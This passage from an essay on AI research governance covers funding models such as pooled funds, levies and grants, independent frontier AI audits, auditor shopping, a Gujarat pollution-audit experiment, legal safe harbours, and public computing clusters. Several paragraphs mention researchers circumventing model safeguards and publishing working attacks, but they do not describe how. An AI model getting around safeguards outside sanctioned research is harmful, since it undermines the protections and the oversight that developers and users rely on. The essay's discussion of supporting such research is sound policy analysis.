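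The design had its hardest test in the late 1990s. The EPA had set limits on fine particles in the air, largely because of two long studies that linked these particles to early deaths. Industry groups demanded the raw data, which the researchers had promised to keep confidential. The institute persuaded the researchers to share the data with an independent team, which reanalysed both studies and in 2000 confirmed their main findings, even though half of the institute's sponsors would have saved money if the team had found the opposite.

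Volkswagen, BMW, Daimler and Bosch set up their own research group in 2007. It paid for an experiment that exposed monkeys to diesel fumes and was meant to show how clean modern engines were. The Volkswagen used in the experiment had software that reduced its emissions during tests. No regulator shared control of the group, and no separate committee was assigned to question its results.

Critics have faulted the Boston institute on several grounds. In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), Sheila Jasanoff described a tension in its early years between keeping its distance from politics and producing work that regulators could use. The institute has also been slow to reach firm conclusions. In 1999 its experts judged that existing studies of railway workers and truck drivers could not support a numerical estimate of the cancer risk from diesel fumes. In 2015 another of its panels decided that newer studies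 could. Both judgments may have been scientifically correct, but the sixteen-year delay suited engine makers. The particle reanalysis didn't satisfy everyone, and in 2013 a congressional committee was still demanding the raw data. The institute's subject is also narrow. It can study how exhaust affects lungs, but it is unlikely to examine whether cities should have fewer cars.

### Pooled funds, levies and grants for AI

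Like the institute, Britain's Alignment Project takes money from companies, foundations and governments, and a public body runs it, so a company that contributes can't simply pick a friendly professor. But because the contributors' shares are secret, outsiders can't tell how much the project would lose if OpenAI or Anthropic left. If a company supplies, say, 40 per cent of a fund and can leave at any time, the staff have a reason to avoid projects that would annoy it.

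The project also keeps its advisers less separate from its researchers. Kahl reports that its advisory board helps guide the focus of the research. Bengio and Zico Kolter, then a director of OpenAI, were on the board. LawZero later received a grant of up to £697,756 for a study that Bengio leads, one of 60 projects. A minister told the House of Lords that the board has no role in choosing grants, which is an important protection. But the minister did not answer a question about what interests board members had declared and whether anyone had stepped aside. Someone who helps set a programme's priorities can favour their own field without seeing an application. Kahl complains that each institution checks its own appointment or grant, and that nobody has shown that they check how one expert's several roles combine. He makes no accusation against Bengio.

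A compulsory levy would stop AI companies from threatening to withdraw their funding. Since the mid-2000s Italy has charged drug companies 5 per cent of what they spend on promotion to doctors, and its medicines agency has used the money for independent research. If AI companies with combined annual revenue of $200 billion paid 0.1 per cent of it, they would raise $200 million a year, about twenty times what the Frontier Model Forum's fund has distributed in total. The companies could still lobby over the rate and over who sits on the grant committee, and the fund would shrink if a crash cut their revenue.

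Ordinary public grants avoid company influence but expose research to political influence. In April 2025 the US National Science Foundation began cancelling grants that no longer fitted the administration's priorities, including research on misinformation. British and American ministers have likewise moved their AI institutes away from work on bias. The Health Effects Institute's mixed funding gives some protection, because neither sponsor can close it alone, though either could halve its budget. Funding a body for ten years at a time would also outlast most governments, but it would make a badly run fund harder to fix.

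In Holman and Bruner's simulation, a public agency reinforced earlier funders' choices. To avoid doing the same, an independent fund would need to set aside some of its money for methods that neither companies nor the main philanthropists support.

### Auditors whom the company doesn't choose

Better grants don't give researchers access to companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that private auditors, both commercial and nonprofit, use confidential information to check companies' claims about safety and security. The auditors would examine the whole organisation, including models it uses only internally, its protection against theft, and how its managers make decisions. They could look at training methods, the allocation of computing power and board records, and interview staff.

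The proposal has four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, in which auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues want the leading companies to reach the second level soon, where auditors get more confidential information and rely less on the company's claims. Auditors at the highest level could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do this. An audit would expire when the facts behind it changed, for instance after a major update to the model.

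Brundage and colleagues do not settle who should pay auditors. An appendix covers the risks of having the audited company pay, and they call for urgent work on alternatives. They would require auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also propose standard contracts to make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor. A nonprofit modelled on the board that oversees American accounting firms could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve the nonprofit's standards. Several of the proposal's contributors work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which could win business from such a system.

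Letting a company shop around for an auditor can greatly increase the chance that a serious fault goes unreported. Suppose each auditor independently has an 80 per cent chance of noticing the fault. If someone else assigns the company one auditor, there is a 20 per cent chance that the fault will be missed. If the company can get provisional opinions from five auditors and hire the one it likes best, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one of them has missed it.

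The best evidence comes from a two-year experiment with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013 by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan. Factories had to hire their own pollution auditors, who very often reported emissions just under the legal limit. For about half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment achieved alone. The results may also not fully apply to AI audits, because a second inspector could check a reading by measuring the same chimney again, while two honest AI auditors may disagree about what to measure.

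### Safe harbours and public computers

Many researchers study AI without any agreement with its developer. To test a model's safeguards, they must try to get around them, which companies' terms of service usually forbid. They may lose their accounts halfway through a study, or fear a lawsuit under American computer crime law. In 2024, Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed a legal safe harbour, in which companies would promise not to sue over research done in good faith, and a technical one, in which they would not suspend researchers' accounts for it. A university could vet the researchers, so that the company wouldn't decide alone who deserved protection.

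Brundage and colleagues would limit the protection to people who follow established good practice, so someone who published a working attack without warning anyone could still be liable. AI researchers have few such practices. At a 2024 workshop described by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, said that ordinary software testing has rules on whom to tell about a flaw and when, but that with AI he writes a paper and posts it online. A flaw in one developer's model may affect hundreds of businesses that have built products on that model, and it's unclear who should warn them.

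A safe harbour protects only research on what the public can already use, so it doesn't give researchers access to internal models or other users' conversations. The EU's Digital Services Act goes further. It lets researchers approved by a national regulator demand internal data from very large online platforms and search engines to study risks to society, if the researchers are independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. A similar right for chatbots would have helped the pharmacist in the invented case at the start.

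Public computers also reduce researchers' dependence on companies for computing power. Britain's Isambard-AI in Bristol has 5,448 advanced Nvidia chips, and California's SB 53 set up a group to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute. A US pilot scheme that began in 2024 gives academics computing time to reduce this dependence, but companies supply much of that time. Nvidia offered $30 million in support and Microsoft $20 million.

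Isambard-AI is powerful enough for researchers to study and modify open-weight models, which anyone can download, but training a frontier model on it would be impractical. If each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the whole machine would need about a year and a half to reach California's frontier-model threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and nobody else could use it during that time. Public computers therefore help most with research on open-weight models, which are some months behind the best closed ones.

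### Cost and security

Large companies can afford audits. Twenty auditors at $500,000 each would cost $10 million a year, or 0.1% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in annual revenue. The same fixed cost would take a far larger share of a startup's revenue, but the proposal by Brundage and colleagues covers only frontier developers.

Security is a stronger objection, because a stolen copy of a frontier model could do great harm and every outsider with access is another person a spy could bribe or hack. If 500 employees already have access, adding 20 auditors increases the number by only 4 per cent, but a small nonprofit may protect its laptops less well than the company does. Auditors can reduce the danger by working on the company's premises and using its equipment. Brundage and colleagues also suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few auditors, or having an AI system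 summarise it for them.

Companies can also use security as an excuse to hide embarrassing facts. When Anthropic redacted most of METR's key evidence, the public could not check its reason for doing so. Brundage and colleagues propose sending full reports to company boards and, in some cases, to regulators. A regulator who had read the full report could order the company to restore any redacted passages that revealed only a mistake.
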